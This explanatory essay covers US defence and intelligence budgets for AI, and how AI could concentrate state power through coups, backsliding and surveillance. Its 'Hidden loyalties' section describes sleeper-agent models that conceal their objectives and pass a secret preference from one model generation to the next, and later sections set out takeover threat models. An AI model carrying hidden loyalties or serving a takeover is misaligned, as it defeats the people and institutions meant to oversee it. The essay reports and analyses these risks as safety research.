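# AI, defence budgets and the concentration of power in governments and intelligence agencies

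## What defence and intelligence budgets are, and what counts as an AI weapon

Governments pay for their armed forces and intelligence agencies out of budgets that a legislature approves, usually once a year and partly in secret. More and more of that money goes to artificial intelligence (AI) software that drafts paperwork, searches satellite photographs, proposes targets to commanders or steers weapons. In April 2026 the White House asked the US Congress for $1.5 trillion for defence in the coming budget year. Of that, $58.5 billion was for AI and the networks that connect commanders with sensors and weapons, according to *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

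Military planners have practical reasons to want these systems. Weapons that find their own targets could keep working where an enemy jams communications, according to the *Defense Primer* (2026) on autonomous weapons from the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress. The US government argued in a 2018 paper that automated targeting can also hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. But *The Business of Military AI* (Ayoub, 2026) warns that without oversight and safeguards, the same technology could endanger civil liberties and lives. Another worry is who ends up in charge of a state that owns these systems.

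### Power concentration and state capacity

Power concentration means that a small group gains control over decisions that used to need the consent or cooperation of many people. It differs from growth in state capacity, where a government gets better at what it already does.

The US defence ministry, the Pentagon, is a simple example of growing capacity. It set up a central AI office in 2018, and the first projects included predicting when equipment would need repair and looking after soldiers' health, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). Having planes that break down less often makes an air force stronger without reducing anyone's say in what the planes are used for.

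A government might replace the several thousand people who run a domestic surveillance programme with software and a dozen administrators. The programme might produce the same files, but it would no longer depend on people who could refuse an order, resign or talk to a legislator. This change would concentrate power even if nobody had broken a law. A single purchase can also do both jobs, so it helps to ask whose agreement the government needed before it had the system and whose it needs afterwards.

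In the United States, the President commands the armed forces but always needs the agreement of Congress to pay for them.

### One dollar, from request to payment

The US fiscal year runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named after the year in which it ends, so fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026. Suppose the Pentagon wants to spend one dollar of fiscal 2027 money on an armed drone.

Proposed defence spending first appears in the President's budget request, which is due by law on the first Monday in February. Presidents often miss the deadline, and the 2027 request came out on 3 April. The request is a proposal and does not allow anyone to spend money.

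The next step is authorisation. The armed services committees of the House and the Senate hold hearings, amend a draft and eventually negotiate a single text, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). This law permits programmes, sets policy for them and recommends amounts, but it provides no money. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the NDAA calls it a fairly reliable guide to what Congress will later fund. The NDAA for fiscal 2025 ran to 794 pages, authorised $883.7 billion and was the 64th in 64 years. Because the NDAA passes every year, it is a convenient place to put rules, and Congress has used it to set rules about autonomous weapons.

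The money itself comes from an appropriation, which different committees write. The Senate Appropriations Committee's (2026) draft for fiscal 2027 provides the sums "out of any money in the Treasury not otherwise appropriated". An appropriations act divides the total by purpose. Money for developing a drone falls under research and development ($145.9 billion in fiscal 2026), while money for buying finished drones falls under procurement ($167.5 billion).

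The White House budget office then releases the dollar to the Pentagon, the Pentagon signs a contract with a manufacturer, and the Treasury pays when the manufacturer has done the work. Signing the contract legally commits the dollar, or "obligates" it. This process can take years. When fiscal 2026 began, the Pentagon still held $382.4 billion from earlier acts of Congress that it had not yet obligated, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations* (2026). So a headline about what the military is "spending" on AI may refer to money requested, authorised, appropriated, obligated or paid, and these amounts can differ greatly.

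The budget process does not always follow the official calendar. For fiscal 2026, the House passed its defence appropriations bill in July 2025 by 221 votes to 209. A Senate committee approved a larger version, which never reached the Senate floor. The Pentagon had no new appropriation on 1 October, and some of its operations shut down for 42 days. Congress ended the shutdown with a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that continues funding at roughly the previous level. After a second, shorter funding gap, the House approved the final act on 3 February 2026 by 217 votes to 214. It provided $839.2 billion, $8.4 billion more than the Pentagon had requested.

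The stopgap funding law for fiscal 2026 barred the Pentagon from using that year's money to start new research programmes or speed up existing production lines. These limits presumably hurt a young field like AI more than they hurt aircraft carriers.

### Discretionary money, mandatory money and reconciliation

The drone dollar above was discretionary money, which Congress decides on in each year's appropriations. Mandatory money comes from other laws, outside that yearly process. Pensions are the classic example, and the only mandatory item in the fiscal 2026 defence act was half a billion dollars for the CIA's retirement fund.

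In July 2025 Congress for the first time passed mandatory defence money, $156.2 billion, through reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass spending by simple majority. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate. Reconciliation therefore lets a party with a narrow majority fund its defence plans without votes from the other party. The Pentagon can commit its $152.3 billion share at any time through fiscal 2029 without returning to Congress each year. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) explains that the armed services committees, which normally provide no money, write the defence part of a reconciliation bill.

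This money has also made the budget figures inconsistent. The Pentagon counted $113.3 billion of it in its fiscal 2026 request, then stated in its financial report that December that all of it was fiscal 2025 money.

The fiscal 2027 request also relies on reconciliation, which would provide $350 billion on top of about $1.15 trillion in discretionary funding. Most of the AI money is in the reconciliation portion. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* lists $46 billion there for government-owned AI infrastructure and $53.6 billion for drones. The Pentagon argues that reconciliation gives it the flexibility to make large, one-time investments in new technology. The House Appropriations Committee, which the President's party controls, called the approach "risky and uncoordinated".

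Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reported that the reconciliation bill looked stuck by early December 2026. Republicans on the Senate Appropriations Committee had drafted a discretionary bill of $1.072 trillion that took over $69 billion of the reconciliation items, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). Democrats had won both chambers in the November elections and would take control in January. The government was running on a stopgap that expired on 11 December, and *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) described a plan to pass the next stopgap in a single package with the NDAA. Every fiscal 2027 figure for military AI was then still a request or a draft.

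### The intelligence budget

The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, nine of which are part of the Pentagon, and funds them through two programmes. The National Intelligence Program covers work for the government as a whole, such as satellite imagery that several departments use. The Director of National Intelligence manages this programme, which funds the whole of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). The Military Intelligence Program covers what the armed forces need for their own operations, and a senior Pentagon official manages it. The two programmes overlap in practice. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on intelligence budgets notes that some projects have drawn on both, and that military intelligence money may go towards improving national systems.

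Both also overlap with the defence budget. The same yearly appropriations act funds the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, and its public totals include the amounts for secret programmes, so adding the intelligence budget to the defence budget counts a lot of money twice. The two differ mostly in who decides the spending and who can examine it. The House and Senate intelligence committees examine the national programme in detail, and the Senate committee writes its own authorisation bill with a classified annex, as the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Senate Report 119-51* shows for fiscal 2026.

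The US government publishes the totals of its intelligence budget requests. The national request for fiscal 2027 was $81.9 billion, the same as the year before, according to *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The military request rose by almost half, from $33.6 billion to $50.0 billion. The only explanation in the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request* is that the total "is aligned to strategic priorities of the Secretary of War". Outsiders cannot tell how much of the increase, if any, is for AI.

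### Four things that "military AI" covers

People use the phrase "military AI" for products that have little in common.

**Office software** does what it would do in any large organisation. For instance, Pentagon programmers use AI to help write code. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that, under rules that took effect in September 2026, programmers must treat AI-written code as unverified, and a human must approve AI changes to anything critical to safety or security.

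**Intelligence analysis** means searching through more data than people could read or watch. A program might compare this week's satellite images of an airfield with last week's and flag any new aircraft. An analyst then works out why the aircraft are there.

**Decision support for targeting** is closer to the use of force. The Pentagon's main example is the Maven Smart System, which combines feeds from many sensors on one screen and helps staff pick out targets and match them with weapons, though a person still orders the strike. The fiscal 2027 request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related network.

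**Autonomous weapon systems** are weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. For example, a drone might fly to an area, search for vehicles that match a stored description, and attack the ones it finds without anyone having picked out those particular vehicles.

The boundaries between these categories are unclear. A model that summarises ordinary emails can also summarise intercepted ones. An officer who approves a computer's list of targets in a few seconds has formally made the decision, but arguably with little human judgement. The categories still matter because different rules apply to each.

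### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

The Pentagon defines autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, its policy for reviewing them before it develops and fields them. The definitions depend on what the human operator does, not on how advanced the machine is.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. "Fire and forget" missiles are semi-autonomous because a pilot chooses the enemy aircraft before launch, and the missile then steers itself to it. An autonomous weapon selects targets itself. Some autonomous weapons are human-supervised, meaning an operator can watch and stop an attack but does not have to approve it first.

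A group of drones attacking a column of tanks is semi-autonomous if an officer found the column and ordered the attack, and autonomous if the officer only marked out a valley and the drones found the column themselves. The hardware and software could be identical in both cases, and nobody on the ground could tell the difference. Remotely piloted drones, which a human flies and fires, are not autonomous weapons, but the fiscal 2027 request combines "autonomous and remotely operated systems" in a single figure of $54 billion.

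The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles or anything that is not itself a weapon, and this last exclusion seems to apply to targeting software such as Maven. It also does not bind the CIA, which has played an active part in armed drone operations, as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out when the Pentagon last revised the text. US policy does not ban autonomous weapons, although many news reports have claimed that it does.

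Other governments do not have to accept these definitions, and international talks have not produced an agreed one. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, finds no agreement on what the term means even within the American debate.

### The main bodies, and why the United States

| Body | Its part |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon (Department of Defense, since September 2025 also "Department of War") | Requests the money, buys the systems, uses them and reviews its own weapons |
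| Intelligence agencies | Collect and analyse information; the CIA stands outside the Pentagon, while the National Security Agency and eight others sit inside it |
| Armed services committees | Write the NDAA, and the defence part of any reconciliation bill |
| Appropriations committees | Write the yearly acts that provide the money |
| Intelligence committees | Oversee the intelligence agencies and see their secret budgets |
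| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Audits the executive branch for Congress |
| AI companies | Build and sell the models and much of the other software |

The Pentagon keeps reorganising its work on AI and autonomous weapons. In August 2025 it moved its chief AI officer down a level, to report to the head of research and engineering. The first director of the AI office created in 2018 took this as a sign that AI was no longer a priority, while supporters said it would get new tools from the laboratory to the battlefield faster. The fiscal 2027 budget request includes $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a new office for drones and other autonomous systems. The Pentagon also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare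 Command*).

Governments do not make the best general-purpose AI themselves. Private firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make the frontier models, the most capable of their time, and can try to attach conditions when they sell to governments. By March 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic were in a dispute over autonomous weapons, and the Congressional Research Service wrote a separate briefing about it for Congress.

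The United States is the main case here as much because of the records it publishes as because of its size. Congress publishes its bills and votes, the Pentagon publishes its weapons directive, and the law requires the government to disclose at least one total for national intelligence. A patient reader can follow an unclassified programme from request to contract. This makes the country unusually easy to study, but it doesn't make it typical. Congress can influence policy by withholding money, and we can infer little from that about a state whose legislature has no such power.

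## How AI could concentrate power in governments and security agencies

A president who wants to shut down the legislature needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to surround the building, police have to remove the members who won't leave, and officials have to keep working and treat the president's orders as valid. Any of them can refuse, stall, resign or call a journalist.

Most worries about AI and state power start from leaders' dependence on other people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, points out that even dictators need soldiers to fight, civil servants to administer and workers to produce, so some power stays spread through society under any constitution. If AI could do this work, a leader would no longer need these people's support. An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure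 of power in which AI systems do work that would otherwise need many human supporters.

Soldiers' reluctance to take part has not always prevented coups. Over 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and a few battalions were sometimes enough when the rest of the army stayed out. But coup attempts are rare in mature democracies. Forethought attributes this to soldiers being loyal to democratic institutions and expecting other soldiers to be loyal too. A plotter therefore has to persuade people who each suspect that the others will refuse.

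Leaders can also concentrate power more slowly through what political scientists call backsliding, in which an elected head of state removes checks on their power from inside the political system. This too needs cooperation, for instance from prosecutors willing to charge the leader's opponents and election officials willing to ignore misconduct.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose the leader of an imaginary country gives an unlawful order to close the legislature. The table shows how many people would have to obey for the order to be carried out, before and after the country automates its army and ministries. All the numbers are invented.

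| Task | People needed before | People needed after |
|---|---|---|
| Control the streets around the legislature | 2,000 | 10 |
| Pass on and supervise orders | 300 | 5 |
| Find and watch opponents | 500 | 10 |
| Keep the ministries running afterwards | 1,200 | 15 |
| Total | 4,000 | 40 |

The leader now needs only one person for every hundred needed before, and the plan is also much easier to keep secret. Suppose that only the people who pass on orders know the plan in advance, and that each of them independently has a 1% chance of warning a court or a newspaper. The chance that nobody talks is about 5% with 300 such people (0.99^300) and about 95% with five (0.99^5).

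Soldiers do not decide independently whether to obey. They watch what other soldiers do, so refusals tend to come in clusters. A leader would also pick the last five officers far more carefully than the original 300. But each refusal has more effect when fewer people remain. If one of ten operators refuses, a tenth of the force is out of action, whereas one soldier in 2,000 going home barely weakens the cordon. So it matters a great deal whether an automated army leaves ten people in control or only one.

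### Systems that obey one leader

An AI system's loyalty depends on the priorities its developers train into it, and the worry is that they will train it to put one person's instructions above the law. Forethought does not expect this to happen by default. Legislators and the public would presumably scrutinize any AI that carries weapons, and many of them would want it to follow the law.

A head of state often commands the armed forces by law, and so has a legitimate reason to ask that military systems obey. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army buys robots in a hurry during a confrontation with a rival power. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict, so in some situations the robots will carry out an illegal order.

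It is also hard to specify how much legal risk a military AI should take, or what it should do when the courts and the president disagree about what is lawful or when it lacks the information to judge. According to Forethought, military AI in April 2025 was designed to follow instructions, and human operators were responsible for keeping its use legal. If an army removes the operators and keeps the design, nobody will be responsible for refusing illegal orders.

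AI could also concentrate power through civilian agencies, without the use of weapons. Officials have some discretion in how they carry out orders, and they can refuse or report an order that looks illegitimate. A leader who replaced an electoral commission's staff with AI that carried out every order would remove that check, possibly without changing any election law.

### Hidden loyalties

A system could also appear to serve the whole government but be trained to favour one person. Researchers have built demonstration models, called sleeper agents, that conceal their real objective until they can act on it. In April 2025 this kind of deception was basic and easy to discover, and putting it into a prominent model took so much technical work that other people would probably have noticed.

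Two developments could change this. First, hidden behaviour might become more sophisticated faster than the methods for detecting it improve, though Forethought accepts that detection will improve too. Second, if AI systems take over AI research, fewer engineers will be around to notice anything odd. Someone in control of that research could have each generation of models pass a hidden preference on to the next, until it reached models used by the army.

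Forethought thinks executives at AI companies are the people most likely to build hidden loyalties into AI systems, ahead of government officials and foreign spies. In that scenario the state could be the victim, so hidden loyalties are a reason for governments to scrutinise AI companies, as well as a reason to scrutinise governments.

### Exclusive access to the strongest models

AI that is better than any human expert at designing weapons, hacking or planning political strategy would help with a takeover even without armed robots. Forethought expects access to such AI to narrow, which would make it harder for different groups to keep one another in check. Training costs are rising, and Forethought cites an estimate that the largest training run would cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. Companies use new models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release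 the most dangerous abilities to the public. Senior executives and officials could still demand unrestricted access for themselves.

A government could concentrate power faster by merging the leading AI companies into one national project. A commission set up by the US Congress has called for a Manhattan Project for AI. The original Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. A successor that did most of its research with AI might need far fewer people, leaving far fewer in a position to object to what it was doing.

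These risks make one another worse. A head of state with exclusive access to a superhuman AI adviser could ask it how to get obedient AI systems into the army. An executive who alone could use the best research models could give an AI system a secret loyalty that outside auditors lacked the tools to detect.

### Cheap surveillance and enforcement

Governments often hold legal powers that they barely use because they lack the staff. Cheap AI labour would let them use those powers in full. An administration that can examine every tax return and every permit will probably find something wrong with most people's, and it can then choose whom to prosecute. Legal limits on surveillance still apply in many countries, but laws that permit searches do not usually limit how many the government can carry out.

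Governments that depend on oil revenue often become less accountable, because they don't rely on taxing their citizens. Forethought and 80,000 Hours both expect something similar if AI companies come to provide most of a government's revenue. Strikes would also lose their force if machines could do the strikers' jobs. More speculatively, 80,000 Hours worries that people who rely on AI systems to understand politics might get subtly biased advice and fail to notice what was happening.

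### What happened when Chinese police bought facial recognition

Coups with robot armies are still hypothetical, but police already use AI for surveillance, and there is some evidence from China about whether it works. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether facial recognition helps local authorities keep control, and whether their purchases also help the companies that sell it.

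The researchers took 9,267 episodes of local unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports, including public demands and threats as well as protests. They then searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 public-security contracts with facial-recognition firms. One police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

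The authorities bought more of this technology after unrest. The study tracked each prefecture (the level of government below a province) from quarter to quarter. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it usually varies, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter, and purchases of high-resolution cameras rose by about 0.4.

It was harder to find out whether facial recognition suppressed unrest. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look useless or even harmful. The study therefore used the weather, which police can't control. Some combinations of weather make unrest more likely, especially on days when there is unrest elsewhere in the country. If facial recognition works, the same weather should lead to less unrest in places that already have a lot of the technology.

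In prefectures where the police had previously bought one standard deviation more AI, the weather's effect on unrest was about a quarter smaller. Where they had bought cameras along with the AI, it was smaller by half or more. Cameras alone made no difference. AI bought by other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals, made no significant difference either, which counts against the idea that well-run places simply have less unrest and buy more technology.

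A year after buying the technology, police forces were also hiring significantly fewer officers, and more of their recruits went to desk jobs instead of patrols. This is a small example of a state needing fewer people on the street to keep order, although it does not show that the state could have done without police.

The result on suppression is weaker than the one on purchases. In the simplest version it is significant only at the 10% level, meaning that if the technology had no effect, chance would produce a result at least this strong up to one time in ten. It passes the usual 5% threshold once Beraja and colleagues account for population. Purchases, unlike the weather, weren't random, so some other difference between heavy and light buyers could explain part of the pattern. Press censorship in China could also distort the counts of unrest. Beraja and colleagues reply that censors mostly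 leave local unrest alone, and that the study's counts closely match those from sources such as Radio Free Asia.

The companies gained too. Firms that won their first police contract after local unrest produced about ten more software products within two years than they otherwise would have, an increase of almost half. Many of these products were for commercial customers, and the firms also became more likely to start exporting. The contracts therefore made the police better at control and helped to improve the technology they would buy next. The researchers see a similar link between state spending and innovation in US military research, which helped to create the internet.

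The study does not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI. Its data covers one technology in a one-party state and ends before today's general-purpose models appeared. It is decent evidence that AI can help an authoritarian government keep crowds off the streets, but it provides little evidence about whether a leader could use AI to overthrow a democracy.

### Is any of this close?

Forethought concedes that its scenarios need AI far more capable than what existed in April 2025. It would have to beat top human experts at weapons development, strategy and hacking, and most of the military scenarios also need machines that can fully replace soldiers. Models have improved a lot since then, but an army of such machines does not yet exist.

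Forecasts of when AI could automate human work are not much use for planning, because the wording of the question can shift the answer by decades. In a survey cited by 80,000 Hours, leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could automate all human tasks by 2047. When the survey asked about all human occupations instead, the 50% date was 2116, 69 years later.

Forethought replies that safeguards have to be in place before the AI systems are. Progress could be abrupt if AI starts to automate AI research, and a government in a crisis is unlikely to write careful rules. This argument seems right for measures that are easy to adopt, such as deciding now what a military system should do when the president and the courts disagree. It is weaker for measures that would greatly reduce military effectiveness today. Surveillance is different because it doesn't require superhuman AI, as its use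 by the Chinese police shows.

### Will existing institutions cope?

Power might stay spread out without any special effort. Voters, journalists, judges and rival politicians stand to lose if a small group takes over, and they will fight it if they notice it in time. Competition between companies could keep good models in many hands. A would-be dictator might also hesitate to rely on AI for fear it would turn on its owner. 80,000 Hours lists several of these reasons and agrees that extreme concentration is far from guaranteed.

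Societies usually have decades to adjust to a new technology, but they may have less time to adjust to AI. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls it "naïve" to assume that the legal order will adapt by itself. Legislatures can be slow; the US Congress was four months late with the fiscal 2026 defence budget. Courts can act much faster and sometimes block a government order within days, but that only helps if the people or machines carrying out the order obey the court.

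Rivalry inside the state is a more convincing safeguard. The United States has separate armed services, many intelligence agencies, and police forces that answer to states and cities. A plotter who controlled one agency's AI would still have to deal with all the other agencies and forces, which would have their own AI. Forethought more or less accepts this, agreeing that a takeover would be hard if everyone had the same capabilities.

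Rival agencies can buy AI models from the same supplier, and a hidden loyalty or security flaw in that supplier's model would then affect all of them at once. The rivals would also have to act against a coup, and small coups have succeeded in the past because everyone else stood aside. Rivalry between agencies could still be a check on power after automation, but that depends on purchasing decisions that officials will probably make based on price and convenience.

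### Is an elected government a safer owner than a company?

Many people would rather have powerful AI controlled by an elected government than by a private company. Voters can remove a government, courts can overrule it and a legislature can cut off its funding. The public has no comparable control over the chief executive of an AI company. If company executives are the most likely source of hidden loyalties, state control seems like the obvious solution.

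Forethought acknowledges that a single national project could also end the race between companies, spend more on safety and protect its models better against foreign spies. 80,000 Hours adds that the risk of terrorists misusing the most dangerous capabilities would be much lower if only one organisation had them. There is also a military argument that a democracy that refused to build these systems while a hostile power built them might not stay a democracy.

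Voters, courts and legislatures can control a government partly because it needs people to carry out its decisions. A state already has an army and a police force. If it also owned the best AI and could use it to replace soldiers and officials, the usual reasons for trusting it would be weaker. 80,000 Hours warns that closer government supervision of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for an official to do so.

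Forethought advises against a single national AI project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. If there has to be one, it wants legislative committees, courts and ideally allied countries to oversee it, and it prefers a partnership with private companies to nationalisation. This is sensible, because an elected government that lets its legislature inspect its models is probably a better owner than a secretive company, but a classified programme that answers only to the president may well be worse.

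### Spreading control over military AI

Most of the remedies in the Forethought report try to make several people's agreement necessary again. One is to buy military AI from several suppliers, so that compromising a single company would not be enough to carry out a coup. But three drone makers might all use the same company's model to design and steer their drones. The suppliers' models also have to come from different companies, and a procurement officer might not think to check that.

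Armies could also divide up command. Junior officers might each control a small group of machines, so that a general would still have to give orders through them. Or large operations might need approval from several senior people, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful orders. Forethought also suggests an off-switch that works separately from the AI and, more tentatively, a ban on using fully autonomous weapons against a country's own citizens. An army that expects to fight a fast war will resist extra approvals because they take time.

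Audits are the main defence against hidden loyalties. Auditors would need to examine a model's internals, its training data, the code that produced it and the record of who changed that code. Developers can also take a digital fingerprint of a finished model and check later that it still matches, which shows that nobody has altered the model since, but not that it had no hidden loyalties to begin with. Auditors with weaker AI than the company they are inspecting may miss problems. The problem would be worse with a single national project, because nobody outside it would have comparable tools and the project's own tools might be compromised.

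Forethought also proposes sharing access to powerful models, with different rules for different abilities. Help with strategy and general reasoning should go to as many people as possible, including opposition parties. Hacking ability should go first to the people who protect critical systems. Weapons design should stay restricted, with several government bodies overseeing it. But each additional holder is another place from which a terrorist group or a foreign government could steal a model.

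### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Another approach is to design AI agents to refuse illegal orders. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that agents in high-stakes settings such as government should obey a broad set of laws, including the core of constitutional and criminal law. They define an agent as a system that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. Such an agent should be loyal to the person it works for, but refuse to break the law for them. They call agents without this limit "AI henchmen", and expect a government staffed by them to be much more prone to tyranny.

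*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes a proposal to make AI agents obey the law and to place legal duties on the agents themselves. Current models can read statutes and court decisions in ordinary language, so an agent could look up the relevant law, reason about it and consult a human lawyer in hard cases. Earlier writers imagined programmers translating a few legal rules into code. Giving AI agents legal duties would be a large change for a legal system that addresses its commands to people, but the proposal builds on the ordinary law of agency, under which a person who acts for someone else keeps an independent duty to obey the law.

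The case for checking in advance that AI agents will obey the law is strongest for governments, because punishing governments afterwards works badly. Officials often have legal immunity, and a president can pardon crimes. Human officials at least worry about prison, their reputation and their conscience, but an AI agent by default does not. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, describe a meeting of more than forty scholars in Cambridge. The participants disagreed about a lot, but few disputed that the threat of lawsuits will deter a government's AI agents less than it deters human officials. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, conclude that governments should verify that agents will obey the law before giving them any government power.

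A serious problem is who decides what the law means. An AI agent might follow a statute's exact words or its purpose, and the two can lead to different answers. One idea from the workshop is that the agent should predict what a court would decide. But in an attempted coup, the courts may be divided, and the leader's lawyers will have written an opinion that the order is legal. Human officers face the same uncertainty, but they reach different conclusions and some refuse, whereas a thousand copies of one model would probably all reach the same conclusion.

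Making AI systems obey the law would not block every route to power either. Forethought notes that some steps towards a coup, such as inserting a hidden loyalty into an AI system, may not be illegal. A leader with a compliant legislature could also change the law first, and the AI systems would then enforce the new law without the hesitation human officials might feel.

Existing laws may also fit AI badly. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that many depend on a person's intent, which is hard to apply to software. An action that is harmless when one person takes it can also be damaging when billions of AI agents do. The workshop participants also worried about perfect enforcement, which people dislike even for laws they support, such as speed limits.

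It is unclear whether AI is good enough at law, though it has improved quickly. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while the company's o3 model earned several A+ grades in spring 2025. But a law school exam is very different from a constitutional crisis. Legal ability is also hard to measure, because tests depend on the country, the answers can leak into a model's training data, and there is often no objective way to grade a legal argument.

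Armed forces will have their own doubts, because an AI that mistakenly refuses an order in battle could get soldiers killed. Forethought also expects people to be reluctant to trust a machine that can decide an order is illegal when the commander insists that it isn't. A narrow rule, such as the ban on using autonomous weapons against a country's own citizens, would still cover the case that matters most for a coup, and it would be easier to test and easier for commanders to accept than a broad duty to obey the law.

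Forethought acknowledges that a determined leader could try to remove any of these safeguards, but thinks they would still help because many people only try to seize power when they see an easy chance. Some safeguards are also outside a leader's direct control. For example, a government can't change a supplier's terms of service without the company's agreement, although this safeguard wouldn't apply if the government trained its own models.

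## Whether security budgets could pay for dangerous AI programmes

A government that wants AI without a supplier's conditions has to train its own models, or make a company train them on the government's terms. Either could cost billions of dollars, and the defence budget is the obvious source of money. Some of the AI it could pay for would be dangerous, meaning that an accident or misuse could do severe harm. Examples are a model trained to shut down power grids and a robot army trained to obey one official.

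Written out as an argument, the worry goes like this:

1. Security budgets are large, and outsiders cannot see how governments spend part of them.
2. Officials can steer some of that money to purposes the legislature never debated.
3. Money buys frontier AI.
4. Secrecy and rivalry with other states weaken the checks that would keep a programme safe.
5. So a state could pay for a dangerous AI programme that its public would reject.

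Officials could secretly fund a dangerous AI programme from a security budget only if the part they can spend unseen is large enough to pay for it. A total budget of $1.5 trillion does little to show that it is.

### Large budgets and vague accounts

The US defence request for fiscal 2027 is large, and parts of it are vague. According to *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request*, from the think tank CSIS, about 70% of the $350 billion that the White House wanted through reconciliation would go to accounts run by the Office of the Secretary of Defense instead of the armed services. That includes all of the roughly $103 billion for new technology and autonomy. The public budget documents give little information about what this money would buy, which CSIS says limits Congress's ability to oversee it. An official in charge of such an account might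 not need to secretly move money from elsewhere to fund a dangerous AI programme, because the account's description is already so broad.

Other AI spending is clearly labelled. *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026) describes an "AI Arsenal" initiative under which the Pentagon would own its AI supercomputers and the secure data centres that house them. Using the budget documents, the Russian state news agency РИА Новости (RIA Novosti), in *Пентагон запрашивает средства на создание единой ИИ-инфраструктуры*, divided the $46 billion infrastructure request into $29.5 billion for supercomputers and chips, $12.3 billion for data centres and $4.2 billion for other equipment. It also found $2.4 billion for classified "AI deterrence" programmes. A Russian state outlet has reasons to make American programmes sound sinister, so this last figure needs confirmation.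 Even if it is right, it is less than 0.2% of the whole budget request.

The public can therefore learn roughly how much computing power the Pentagon wants, but not what it would train. A dangerous programme would be easier to hide in a publicly known data centre than in a secret one.

Congress has not agreed to pay for any of this. In July 2026 the House passed a budget plan with $60 billion for defence through reconciliation, about a sixth of the request, and the Senate put off voting on its own version. A stopgap law would not provide the money, because it does not continue funding that came from reconciliation. In November Legal 500 warned of a growing risk that a stopgap would last all year, and reported that the incoming Democratic majority had promised intense oversight of Pentagon contracts and investments. Congress therefore seems unlikely to pass this part of the budget, which is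 also the vaguest, in full.

Officials can also move money Congress has already provided, within limits Congress sets. Those limits matter more for a hidden programme than the size of the total budget.

### What one or five per cent would buy

If officials steered 1% of a $1.5 trillion budget into AI that the public had not debated, they would be spending $15 billion, and 5% would be $75 billion. By comparison, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to a count that Tom's Hardware published after the companies' first-quarter results.

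The last two rows of the table come from *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI. These rows show what the United States would spend on AI in a year if it devoted the same share of its economy to AI as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon programme took at its peak.

| Yearly sum | Billions of dollars | Share of the four firms' $725 billion |
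|---|---|---|
| 1% of the defence request | 15 | 2% |
| Government-owned AI infrastructure, as requested | 46 | 6% |
| 5% of the defence request | 75 | 10% |
| Manhattan Project's peak share of the economy | 122 | 17% |
| Apollo's peak share of the economy | 244 | 34% |

A frontier model costs far less than $725 billion, so comparing these figures makes the state look like a smaller investor than it could be. Most of the $725 billion pays for buildings and equipment that serve customers around the world, including for everyday uses such as photo storage. Forethought cites a cost of about $1 billion for the largest training run, so $15 billion would on paper pay for several.

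Besides the training run itself, a developer has to pay for failed experiments, staff and, before long, newer chips. Fifteen billion dollars a year might be enough to build one competitive model, but probably not to stay at the frontier.

A dangerous programme might not need frontier AI. Removing the safeguards from an existing model costs far less than training a new one, and surveillance already works without the most advanced AI, as in China. The 1% is therefore more worrying for surveillance and hacking than for a race to build the most capable AI.

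### Strategic Computing, 1983 to 1993

The Pentagon has tried to fund the development of advanced AI before. In 1983 its research agency, DARPA, launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, a plan to advance chips, computer designs and AI software together until they produced machine intelligence. DARPA chose three demonstrations to drive the research: a driverless vehicle for the Army, an automated assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help the Navy manage battles. Fear of a Japanese government computing project helped persuade Congress to fund the initiative.

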